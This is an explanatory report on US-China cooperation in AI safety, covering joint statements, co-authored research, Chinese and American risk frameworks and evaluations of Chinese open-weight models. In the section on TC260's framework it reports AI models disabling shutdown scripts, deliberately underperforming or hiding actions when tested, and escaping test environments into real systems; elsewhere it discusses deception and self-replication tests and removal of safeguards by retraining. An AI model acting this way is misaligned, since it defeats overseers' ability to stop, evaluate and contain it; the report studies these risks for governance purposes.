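The writers also claim that much of this knowledge can be shared with little or no loss of competitive advantage. The ratings by Bucknall and colleagues are less optimistic, especially for harder hacking tests and studies of how much a model helps someone make a weapon, which are two of the agenda's priorities.

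### A joint review of the evidence

The Singapore writers could draw on the International AI Safety Report, an existing review chaired by Bengio and commissioned by countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member of an advisory panel. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that the independent experts collectively had full discretion over the text.

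More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose listed authors include Yao, Zhang and Zeng. The report gives people in both countries a common source on which to base their arguments. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), cited it in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), shortly before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, and singled out AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as subjects for the two countries.

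*Disappointed But Not Surprised*, in the newsletter equitablefutures (2026), claims that the United States declined to back the 2026 edition of the report while China supported it. If so, the two governments disagreed about endorsing the report, but this did not stop American and Chinese scientists from working on the same text.

### The Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue

CISS also runs a smaller Track II dialogue with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Track II dialogues are meetings of experts who do not speak for their governments. The two organisations began the talks in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, both private, have funded the talks.

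The group focuses mainly on national security. On a Brookings podcast, an American participant said the purpose was to find ways to reduce the risk of an unintended conflict. The group's most technical product is a glossary, which the two organisations published in August 2024 and updated in January 2026. It gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side, without imposing a single definition, so readers can see where the meanings differ.

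In January 2026, members of both delegations published a collection of essays on the misuse of AI by non-state actors. They asked whether, and under what conditions, the two countries could coordinate against it, and whether a bilateral agreement would be enough. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan considers the misuse of advanced AI one of the most pressing challenges the technology poses. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, quote Chan's recommendations: official channels for discussing AI risks, non-binding safety guidelines, and limited sharing of information about misuse and accidents.

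The focus on non-state actors avoids some of the hardest questions between the two governments, because neither has to give up or reveal a weapon to agree that criminals should not have it. But an American agency that reports an attempted attack may reveal how it detected the attacker, so even this limited sharing has some of the risks that Bucknall and colleagues describe.

### What became of the requests

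The requests for funding seem to have had little effect. At Ditchley Park and in Beijing, the signatories wanted developers and governments to devote at least a third of their spending on AI research to safety. In Venice, they proposed international funds worth "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development. The London statement sets no target. *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a China Focus essay by Yaqi Li, a recent graduate in international relations, attributes funding for Track II research mainly to private foundations.

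Researchers are still trying to make the red lines testable. More than two years after the Beijing meeting, the Singapore agenda lists clear and usable red lines as a priority for future research. The Beijing signatories also wanted programmes for visiting researchers. There have been some visits. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes a joint seminar at Tsinghua in March 2026, but a seminar is much less than a programme of joint research.

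Government institutes run many of the tests that the scientists called for. But the statements deserve little of the credit, since the Venice signatories themselves attributed the institutes to two earlier summits between governments.

Chinese companies made some safety commitments of their own in December 2024. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology announced a new version at a Shanghai conference on 26 July 2025, the day after the IDAIS meeting there ended. The new version added promises on frontier risks and international cooperation, according to the Chinese text in Secrss' *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), and the academy planned to follow up with disclosures and tests. Two members of the academy also signed the IDAIS statement, but one day was too short for the statement to have caused the revision.

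DNA screening may have a better chance of becoming policy than most of the other requests. The London and Singapore scientists both asked for it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association have also jointly called for cooperation to prevent non-state actors from misusing biology. An expert in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* sees "a small but genuine possibility" that the two governments will agree on screening or on safeguards for models.

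### Signatures and commitments

Signing a joint statement does not commit a scientist's laboratory to anything. Anthropic, for example, did not promise to follow the recommendations that Bowman signed in Shanghai. Casper and Mindermann (2026), two of the lead writers of the new Singapore agenda, note that contributors express their own views, which may differ from those of their employers. The agenda also acknowledges that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. More research would have helped in those cases only if the companies had stronger reasons to use it.

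The signatories also have unequal access to their governments. In Beijing and Shanghai, they presented their statements to senior Chinese officials, but IDAIS's accounts of the first four dialogues mention no comparable meeting with American officials. According to the essay in China Focus, American Track II participants mostly work separately from the experts who advise Congress on competition with China. Chinese participants are closer to their government, which gives them more influence but makes it harder for foreigners to tell whether their opinions are independent.

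Supporters reply that the two countries cannot do much together until they agree on what their terms mean. MacCarthy and Schonander credit the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue with helping to prepare the official talks of May 2024. This is hard to test because the governments might have met anyway. They did not meet again for more than two years, and no formal process brings the glossary's definitions into the American government's technical standards.

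Chinese and American researchers need to agree on terms. President Xi Jinping has spoken publicly about the risk of losing control of AI, but DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford publication, warns that it is not clear he meant systems that act against their developers' intentions, as Western safety researchers might assume. An essay in the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published a day before his speech, used a broader idea of human control that included preserving people's own judgement and power. A Chinese and an American laboratory that wanted to test for loss of control would first have to agree on what it means, because a test of whether a model resists shutdown does not measure whether its users have stopped thinking for themselves.

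## Safety papers written by authors in both countries

Researchers who write a paper together have to agree on a question, a method and what the results mean, so a joint paper is better evidence of collaboration than signatures on a joint statement. Joint papers are also fairly easy to count, because authors list the institutions they work for. But the existing counts cover different kinds of research and different years, and give different impressions of whether Chinese and American researchers are working together less.

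### How often they write together

Bucknall and colleagues used the Country Activity Tracker, a database of AI research from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, to find which countries' researchers most often wrote safety papers with Americans. China overtook Britain in 2017 and stayed ahead through 2022, where the series ends because the data for 2023 and 2024 were incomplete. Americans wrote most of their safety papers without foreign co-authors.

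A paper counts once for each foreign country where a co-author works. If researchers in California, Beijing and London write a paper together, it adds one to China's total and one to Britain's, so adding up the countries' shares does not show how many American papers had foreign co-authors. A paper with one Chinese author among 40 also counts as much towards China's total as a paper by one Chinese and one American scientist. The series stops at 2022, so it includes little research on the chatbots and agents that safety researchers mostly study now.

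The same observatory counted more than 46,000 joint papers by Chinese and American researchers across all of AI in a decade, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). Britain and Australia were a distant second and third among China's partners. The ten-year total does not show how many of the papers concern safety, or whether the annual number is rising or falling.

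Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney has studied 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years. She told The Wire China (*The AI Science Separation*, 2026) that the share written jointly by Chinese and American researchers had been declining in recent years, and her study found that their partnership in AI peaked in 2019. She sees two clusters forming in world research, one around each country. This is consistent with the safety series, because China can remain the Americans' most frequent partner while the partnership shrinks, as long as no other country overtakes it.

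The most recent count covers papers at NeurIPS, a leading annual machine learning conference. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI Than You Think* found authors from institutions in both countries on 141 of 5,290 papers in 2025, and on 134 of 4,497 in 2024. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* also reports that the conference accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, so WIRED seems to have checked all of that year's papers.

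WIRED describes the amount of joint work as fairly constant. The conference had seven more joint papers than the year before, but it grew by almost 18%, so their share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%. A drop that small could easily be chance, although it is in the same direction as Zhang's trend. The count covers all of machine learning, and the conference accepted only about a quarter of submitted papers.

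WIRED's figures show well over a hundred collaborations between the two countries at the conference, but fewer than 3% of the papers were joint, so a well-connected researcher may not know anyone who has written one. Mengye Ren of New York University, the conference's communications chair in 2025, told The Wire China that from personal observation he knew of "very few, if any" such collaborations.

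All these counts classify papers by where their authors work, so a paper by five Tsinghua graduates at Stanford counts as American. This is a sensible way to measure whether institutions in the two countries work together, but it leaves out a large part of the connection between the countries. KrASIA notes that American companies and institutions rely heavily on Chinese talent.

Corporate laboratories are harder to classify. In 1998 Microsoft set up a research laboratory in China, now called Microsoft Research Asia. A team there introduced deep residual networks in 2015, a design that Bucknall and colleagues credit with greatly advancing deep learning. If the laboratory's staff wrote a paper with colleagues at Microsoft's American headquarters, it would count as joint under a classification by location. But it would provide little evidence about whether rivals can work together, because all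 the authors would have the same employer.

### The growth of Chinese safety research

Chinese researchers have meanwhile published much more safety research of their own. Concordia AI counts papers on frontier AI safety for a regular report. The first of the three editions below, *The State of AI Safety in China*, appeared in May 2024. The figures from the 2025 edition come from ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다*. Those from the 2026 edition come from *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, a Bloomberg column by Catherine Thorbecke published in The Korea Times.

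| Edition | Chinese papers on frontier AI safety |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Nearly 15 a month over the previous six months |
| 2025 | 26 a month, up from 11 a year earlier |
| July 2026 | Monthly output up by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026 |

If output in June 2025 was close to the average of 26, 60% growth would mean about 42 papers a month by April 2026. This is a rough estimate, because a single month can be far from the average. The figures for 2024 also do not match exactly, probably because the first edition's average covers only six months.

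Some of the growth in Chinese safety papers must come from the growth of AI research in general; submissions to NeurIPS, for example, rose by 38% in 2025. Concordia AI's figures show that many more safety papers exist, but they are weak evidence that Chinese researchers have become more interested in safety relative to other subjects. They are not evidence of more joint work, because Chinese output can grow just as fast without American co-authors.

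The work has also spread beyond a few teams. The 2024 edition identified 11 research groups that had written a substantial portion of the papers, and the number of such groups had tripled by the next edition, according to ZDNet Korea's headline. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory accounts for about one in ten papers in Concordia AI's database, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*.

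### Shared subjects

Chinese researchers now work on all five subjects covered by the Beijing statement's red lines. The table's examples come from the 2024 report and Concordia AI's newsletter, including its issues on self-replication and protein models, coding models and deception.

| What no AI system should do | Chinese research on the subject |
|---|---|
| Copy or improve itself without approval | Papers that measure the risk of AI agents replicating themselves |
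| Increase its power unduly | Tests of "power-seeking" in language models |
| Substantially help to design weapons of mass destruction | Work on the misuse of AI in biology and chemistry; safer protein models |
| Carry out serious cyberattacks on its own | A state-affiliated think tank's tests of whether coding models have safeguards against misuse for hacking |
| Consistently mislead its designers or regulators | Papers on deception by AI |

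By mid-2025, Chinese groups were actively studying interpretability, how to detect deception, and how to align systems more capable than people, all topics on which they had previously done very little. In 2026, AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* covered technical papers on interpretability and the security of agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Thorbecke says the spread of agents has shifted Chinese concerns more broadly, from what AI systems can say to what they can do.

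Chinese and American researchers can learn a lot from each other without writing papers together, since they work on similar problems and much of the research is public. But results from separate studies are harder to compare. If a Chinese team gives an agent a server and the password it needs to copy itself, and an American team makes the agent find the password, the two teams will get different rates of self-replication from the same model. Co-authors would have to settle such details before running the test.

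The choice of subject can reduce the risks of sharing research. In biology, for example, researchers can study how a model that predicts or designs proteins can be made to refuse dangerous requests, without writing the sensitive questions that a biological-weapons test requires. Such a project would probably be easier for the two countries to share.

### Joint reviews and policy papers

The best-known joint works are reviews, research agendas and policy papers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the largest review. Its contributors include Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington. They assessed existing evidence on what advanced models can do and how well safeguards work, so nobody had to give a foreign colleague access to an unreleased model.

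Ng and Singer had already worked together on *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), about how countries could review the evidence jointly. Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative published that paper, which had more than 20 authors. Concordia AI, Carnegie and the Oxford group then produced *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* in March 2025. The idea in its title, that every country benefits when AI is safe, had appeared in the Venice statement six months earlier.

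Several people worked on more than one of these papers. Singer is also an author of the study by Bucknall and colleagues, as is Robert Trager of Oxford, who worked on the 2024 paper with Ng. The essay in China Focus argues that such personal connections help research cooperation survive when relations between governments worsen, because people can keep working together through another institution if they can no longer do so through the first. That seems right, but it also means much of the joint work may depend on a few people.

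The essay also claims that joint research on AI governance intensified after President Trump returned to office in January 2025. Its examples include the Brookings and Tsinghua glossary, the Singapore agenda and a March 2026 workshop at Fudan University in Shanghai, where the Safe AI Forum and Chinese scholars compared their countries' rules for frontier AI. None of these is an experiment on a model. The claim is compatible with Zhang's finding that joint papers make up a shrinking share of research, because meetings and policy documents can increase while co-authorship declines.

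Reviews and policy papers resemble protocols, the area that Bucknall and colleagues rated least risky. But sceptical readers cannot check a co-author's judgement about regulation the way they can check an experiment on an open-weight model, by repeating it. According to China Focus, doubts about the independence of Chinese co-authors affect which joint projects are feasible.

The series up to 2022 shows that Chinese and American authors have written ordinary technical papers on safety together. But the series compares countries rather than subjects, and WIRED's total covers a whole conference. Neither shows whether joint authors prefer interpretability to agent safety, or whether they avoid tests for weapons knowledge.

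### Why companies contribute little

Chinese developers publish some of their research openly. For example, a member of Alibaba's Qwen team led one of the top papers at NeurIPS in 2025. But Chinese developers publish much less about safety. Concordia AI's 2025 report examined 13 leading developers and found that nine had published technical reports, but only three gave specific results from safety tests. None gave results on biological or chemical weapons or on loss of control.

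The 2026 edition found that five of ten leading developers had reported safety results alongside at least one release in the previous year. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found safety results for only 31, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The two findings are consistent because the first survey counted developers that had reported results for at least one release, while SemiAnalysis counted individual models.

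SemiAnalysis also found no major Chinese developer that had published tests covering hacking, biology and loss of control for a frontier text model. The companies may have run such tests privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers. Outside researchers can't compare unpublished results, so a joint paper on how Alibaba and OpenAI test for weapons knowledge would need much more information from Alibaba.

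Employees of developers in both countries contributed to the Singapore agenda, so the companies do not forbid all joint work on safety. But listing research priorities requires far less disclosure than publishing the results of a dangerous-capability test. Universities and state-backed laboratories are more natural partners than companies for technical papers, especially since China has few independent safety organisations.

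Those organisations have very little money, and American donors cannot easily make up the difference. ChinaTalk estimates that Western philanthropists spend $250–600 million a year on AI safety. But a 2016 Chinese law requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the oversight of public-security authorities. In the years after the law, many Chinese non-profits went from raising 80–90% of their money abroad to raising 80–90% of it at home. An American foundation could therefore have trouble funding the Chinese half of a joint project.

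### Fear of attracting attention

American academics also hesitate to work with Chinese colleagues. The first Trump administration's China Initiative was a programme against economic espionage, but it ended up mainly targeting scholars of Chinese heritage, according to The Wire China. A computer scientist at a leading public university told the magazine he was very careful about contact with colleagues in China, even though his research was public. Ren said people worried about even giving a talk at a Chinese university.

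Visa restrictions have made contact harder too. The same computer scientist said his university now struggled to find any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. This could reduce joint research for years, because people often keep writing papers with former classmates and supervisors after they move to another country.

Some Chinese researchers decided not to submit papers to NeurIPS in 2026 after the conference briefly announced a ban on institutions under American sanctions that March. They feared that submitting would look politically incorrect and damage their careers. One researcher at a Chinese university found the decision especially difficult because his co-authors worked in different regions, institutions and companies and had different priorities.

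## Risk frameworks written in parallel

Researchers who agree on how to test a model may still disagree on what its developer should do if it scores alarmingly well. Developers and institutes write safety frameworks, which are rules on which dangerous capabilities to test for and what to do when a model reaches a threshold. Chinese and American organisations have mostly written their frameworks separately, although the Chinese ones draw heavily on Western research.

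### Red lines, yellow lines and zones

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in 2025 and a second version in July 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version and adapts it to open-weight models. Brian Tse heads Concordia AI, and three of his seven co-authors work for Z.ai, which makes the GLM models.

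The second version sets limits for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. A red line is an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model may be getting close to one. Testers use these lines to place a model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** the developer can release the model with standard precautions.
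- **Yellow:** the model needs stronger safeguards and specific authorisation.
- **Red:** the developer has to take extraordinary measures, such as restricting further development or use.

A developer whose model is in the yellow or red zone should keep reducing the risk and re-evaluating the model until the risk is acceptable.

Because red lines are outcomes, testers cannot determine the zone from a test score alone. If a model solves 80% of a set of hacking exercises, whether criminals could use it to shut down a hospital also depends on who can get the model, how well they can use it, and what protections surround it. The first version of the framework therefore had testers consider together the environment in which people use the model, the possible sources of a threat, and the capabilities that would make the harm possible. Tse and colleagues focus especially on "bottleneck" capabilities,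 which most directly determine whether an attack can succeed.

They also consider how well a society could withstand the harm. In their version, a model crosses a threshold when the danger from the other three factors exceeds what society can absorb. They recommend an overall judgement but give no formula for it, so two careful evaluators could put the same model in different zones. The judgement also depends on the country. This is a problem for open-weight models, because a release that is tolerable in a country with good cyber defences is just as easy to download in a country without them.

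### What the laboratory found

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab applied the first version of the framework to recent models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, deception, self-replication, and collusion between systems. None of the models crossed a red line.

The models did not cross the yellow lines for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research either. For deception and self-replication, most were in the green zone, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were in the yellow zone. For persuasion, most models were in the yellow zone. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and wanted more detailed study before making stronger claims.

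The cyber result is now out of date. It came nine months before the closed models of April 2026 that showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI has recorded.

Shanghai AI Lab updated its work in February 2026 with *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which uses more complex cyberattack scenarios and tests whether language models can persuade one another. It also examines "mis-evolution", in which an agent becomes less safe as it adds to its own memory and tools. The researchers measured these risks and tested ways to reduce them. But the update covers only five areas and leaves out biological and chemical risks, where the first report's findings had been least certain.

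### When the developer cannot recall the model

For a model in the yellow zone, the second version of the framework relies on checking customers' identities, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where people use it. A developer that publishes the weights loses these controls. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend restricted or staged release for open-weight models in this zone. The developer might, for example, offer the model only through its own service at first or give the weights only to approved researchers. It should suspend the release of a model in the red zone.

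They also recommend lower thresholds for open-weight models, because a release gives everyone access at the same time. An ordinary user may not know how to remove a model's safeguards, but a professional team can remove them and publish the altered model for others to download. Testers should therefore measure what a skilled attacker could get out of the model after retraining it, instead of how it behaves at release.

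Few safeguards withstand such an attacker. Researchers have reversed some of the best "unlearning" methods by training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Filtering the training data holds up much better and doesn't reduce performance on unrelated tasks. However, a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt or let the model search for it.

Tse and colleagues would decide how much testing an open-weight model needs by comparing it with the best closed models. A model better than any closed one would get the most intensive tests and an outside audit, one that matches them would get standard tests, and one well behind would get simpler tests. They reason that a release adds little danger if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere.

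One objection is that each release may look acceptable on its own because it is only slightly more dangerous than the models already available, yet many such small increases can add up to a large one. Tse and colleagues acknowledge this and want developers to review periodically whether the threshold should change. They do not say how much total risk would be too much.

### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

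Each of the laboratory's reports covers a single point in time. To follow changes over time, Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in 2025, and its first report covered the third quarter of that year. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, the platform covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and was the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. Developers already published their own test results, but nobody had standardised or independently checked them.

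The platform covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. It runs benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, and combines the results into a risk index. A model's index goes up if it is more capable of doing harm, and down if its safeguards work better. A very capable model with strong safeguards can therefore have a similar index to a less capable model with poor safeguards.

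Counting safeguards in a combined index is reasonable for a closed model but can be misleading for an open-weight one. If an attacker can remove the safeguards, the capability score is a better guide to the danger than the combined index. Tse and colleagues point to evidence that the difference between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them grows as models get larger. An index that gives full credit for safeguards would therefore understate the risk most for the largest open-weight models.

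Concordia AI's report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in August that, in the next update, risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI had released a new version of the platform in July, so a change in the tests or scoring might account for part of the rise.

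### The government's guidance

Unlike the laboratory and Concordia AI, the Cyberspace Administration of China regulates AI companies. Under its guidance, TC260 has published three versions of a broader framework. The latest came out on 14 September 2026, at the opening of a national cybersecurity week in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

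TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) covers much more than extreme risks. It divides risks into flaws in AI itself, problems in how people use it, and wider effects on society. The risks include false answers, biased data, leaks of personal information, robots that injure people, and emotional dependence on machines. TC260 gives much more attention to AI agents than to most other applications, with a separate appendix on managing their risks.

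Some passages closely resemble the concerns of American safety researchers. In the preface, TC260 warns that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that people may not be able to predict or control where this leads. It also warns that a model pursuing a goal may acquire permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive the people evaluating it, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions.

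TC260 gives examples from industry reports. Some models were told to stop but kept working by changing or disabling the script that would have shut them down. Others noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Still others, trying to improve their test scores, exploited flaws in a test environment to escape it and broke into real systems. The last example closely matches an intrusion by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face in July 2026.

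The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* traces how TC260 has taken loss of control more seriously with each version of its risk framework. In 2024, TC260 could not rule out that a future AI might replicate itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle that developers should prevent loss of control. The 2026 version also describes incidents that have already happened.

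Not all Chinese institutions share this level of concern. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that very advanced AI might escape control but ranked this risk as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

TC260 makes recommendations to developers, companies that deploy AI, and users, with separate safety guidelines for each stage from research to everyday use. According to Tse and colleagues, it recommends that developers and open-source communities agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and responsibilities that come with a downloaded model, and specify prohibited uses. It also wants everyone to match their precautions to the level of risk. TC260 introduced these levels in 2025 and bases them on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used, according to SESEC's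 *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

Ignoring this advice does not in itself break the law, because TC260 writes standards and guidance rather than laws or binding regulations. Carnegie Endowment (2025) said the previous version was not binding either, but thought it might indicate what technical standards and regulations would follow. Chinese companies therefore have a practical reason to read the framework carefully, even though nobody can fine them under it.

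### Chinese and American frameworks side by side

OpenAI published the second version of its framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. Anthropic rewrote its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026.

| | Risk areas | Type of threshold | Required response | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks; manipulation; loss of control | Unacceptable outcomes, with early-warning signs | Stronger safeguards in the yellow zone; restrictions or suspension in the red zone | Third-party audits for the most capable open-weight models |
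| TC260 | Flaws in AI, problems in use and effects on society, including loss of control | Levels based on use, intelligence and scale | Recommended precautions for each level | China's wider system includes security assessments and outside tests |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical risks; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | "High" and "Critical" levels of capability | Safeguards before release at High, and also during development at Critical | Outside tests when OpenAI considers them necessary |
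| Anthropic | Include chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research | Capabilities, such as help with new biological weapons | Published safety plans and reports on risk | Anthropic has proposed independent monitors inside AI companies |

The three frameworks for frontier models overlap on biological and chemical risks and on the risk of people losing control of AI, though they describe loss of control differently. Tse told the Singaporean broadcaster CNA that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ on how to frame and prioritise them (*How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*).

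A capability threshold is easier to test than an unacceptable outcome, because testers can give a model tasks and see whether it completes them, without having to predict who will attack whom. But a capability matters only because of the harm it might cause, so a developer has to make that prediction when it sets the threshold. Chinese and American methods are therefore more similar than the table suggests. They also do not divide strictly by country. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a comparison of companies' safety practices, found that Meta, an American company, had the only outcome-based thresholds among the developers it reviewed.

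None of the four documents is a law, and the American companies can change their own rules. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

### A model that can help with cyberattacks

Suppose a Chinese company has trained a coding model that is good at finding security flaws, and wants to publish the weights. Under the framework of Tse and colleagues, the company would first retrain a copy of the model to be as good at hacking as possible. It would compare this copy with closed models and existing hacking tools to see how much more an attacker could do with it. It would then consider which groups could run such a large model and how quickly defenders could fix the flaws.

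If the company put the model in the yellow zone, it would delay full release. Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3. Citing the risk of misuse, it first let selected security partners examine the model under controlled conditions. It then gave more people access, including through its online service, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The delay gave defenders some time to prepare.

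OpenAI would first assess the model's capability. Its framework rates a model High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets on its own. It rates a model Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. At either level, OpenAI could still release the model through its own service if it judged the safeguards sufficient. There it could watch for attackers, close their accounts, and restrict the most dangerous functions to approved security teams.

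The two developers could agree on what the model can do and still make different decisions. Tse and colleagues expect this, since they recommend lower thresholds for open-weight models. If American and Chinese officials wanted a common red line for hacking, they would have to decide whether it should be lower for models that anyone can download.

### Shared methods and remaining differences

Much of the Chinese framework for open-weight models comes from Western research. It recommends simulated attacks like those OpenAI's researchers ran in 2025, when they trained an open-weight model for biological and cyber misuse to estimate the worst that others could do with it. It also relies on AISI's work on safeguards. Stephen Casper, who argued in The Wire China for cooperation on open-weight models, commented on the framework. Concordia AI gathered ideas for it at workshops in Paris and Shanghai,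 the latter held with FAR.AI, an American research organisation.

Public benchmarks allow more direct comparison. Concordia AI can run the same test on an OpenAI model and a DeepSeek model, and an American group can repeat it with the same instructions, tools and number of attempts. But the scores may be too high for models whose developers tuned them to the public questions.

Common software such as AISI's Inspect would help when the test questions are secret. Inspect separates the questions from the answering procedure and the scoring method, so Chinese and American testers could use the same procedure and scoring with different questions. Their scores would not be directly comparable, since one set of questions might be harder, but they could rule out differences in how they ran the tests.

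Political content is harder to reconcile. TC260 treats it as a safety failure when a model produces illegal information, and Chinese law prohibits much political speech that is legal in the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic do not list political speech among the severe risks in their frameworks. TC260 also lists foreign export controls as a risk to China's AI supply chain, which no American framework does. A joint test could leave these subjects out, because tests of hacking or biology do not require agreement on them.

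The two sides also differ on when outsiders should examine a model. Anthropic wants independent monitors to work inside AI companies. China has not proposed this, and according to CNA it relies instead on developers' obligations, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. Tse and colleagues do want auditors to have full access to an open-weight model, including its weights and internal workings, before release. But an auditor who arrives after training may learn little about what the model did during it. The escapes from test environments that TC260 describes show that a model can cause harm before release.

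Publishing the weights partly makes up for this, since outsiders can examine the finished model for as long as they like. It does not help when a company uses a dangerous model internally and never publishes it. Even an American company's outside checks on such a model may be weak. The Future of Life Institute found that companies' external reviews were "far from independent".

### Use by commercial developers

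The main doubt about the Chinese frameworks is whether the companies that build the most popular models use them. Neither the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, nor Concordia AI, which does not develop large models, can make Alibaba or DeepSeek delay a release.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed 12 developers that had published safety frameworks, including companies in South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates but none in China. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* compared eight developers and named a framework for each of the five American ones, but none for the three Chinese ones, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Few Chinese developers publish detailed safety results either, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company follows similar rules in private.

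There has been some progress since then, mostly at Z.ai. By December 2025 it was sharing more about how it assessed risks, according to the Future of Life Institute. It released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026 and wrote the open-weight framework with Concordia AI that November. Other companies have at least taken some precautions. Concordia AI's newsletter reported in October that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot AI had taken steps to curb Kimi's use in cyberattacks.

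This evidence is still limited. Tse and colleagues base their description of the GLM-5.3 release on Z.ai's own statement, and Z.ai employees helped write the description. The release also came before the framework, so the framework cannot have caused it. The framework consists of recommendations and does not commit Z.ai to anything. A better test will come when Z.ai has a model that falls in the yellow or red zone under the company's own rules while a competitor is about to publish a similar one.

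## Tests of Chinese open-weight models by American and other evaluators

Few Chinese developers publish detailed safety results, but outsiders can test an open-weight model without asking its developer. CAISI did this with GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, ran the model on its own cloud servers, and repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores. Its results matched Z.ai's, which suggested that it had set the model up correctly.

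President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs CAISI to study Chinese frontier models and publish its evaluations. CAISI must also assess how widely people use foreign AI and the state of international competition, so its reports cover more than safety.

### Capability

CAISI's reports between September 2025 and July 2026 included these five, the last of them written jointly with AISI:

| Chinese models | Date | American models for comparison | Main result on capability |
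|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | The best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind the American frontier |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older |
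| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Leading closed models, unnamed | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, against 28.5 |

CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, used 19 benchmarks in its 2025 report on DeepSeek. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost all the benchmarks. GPT-5 mini achieved similar results to V3.1 for 35% less on average.

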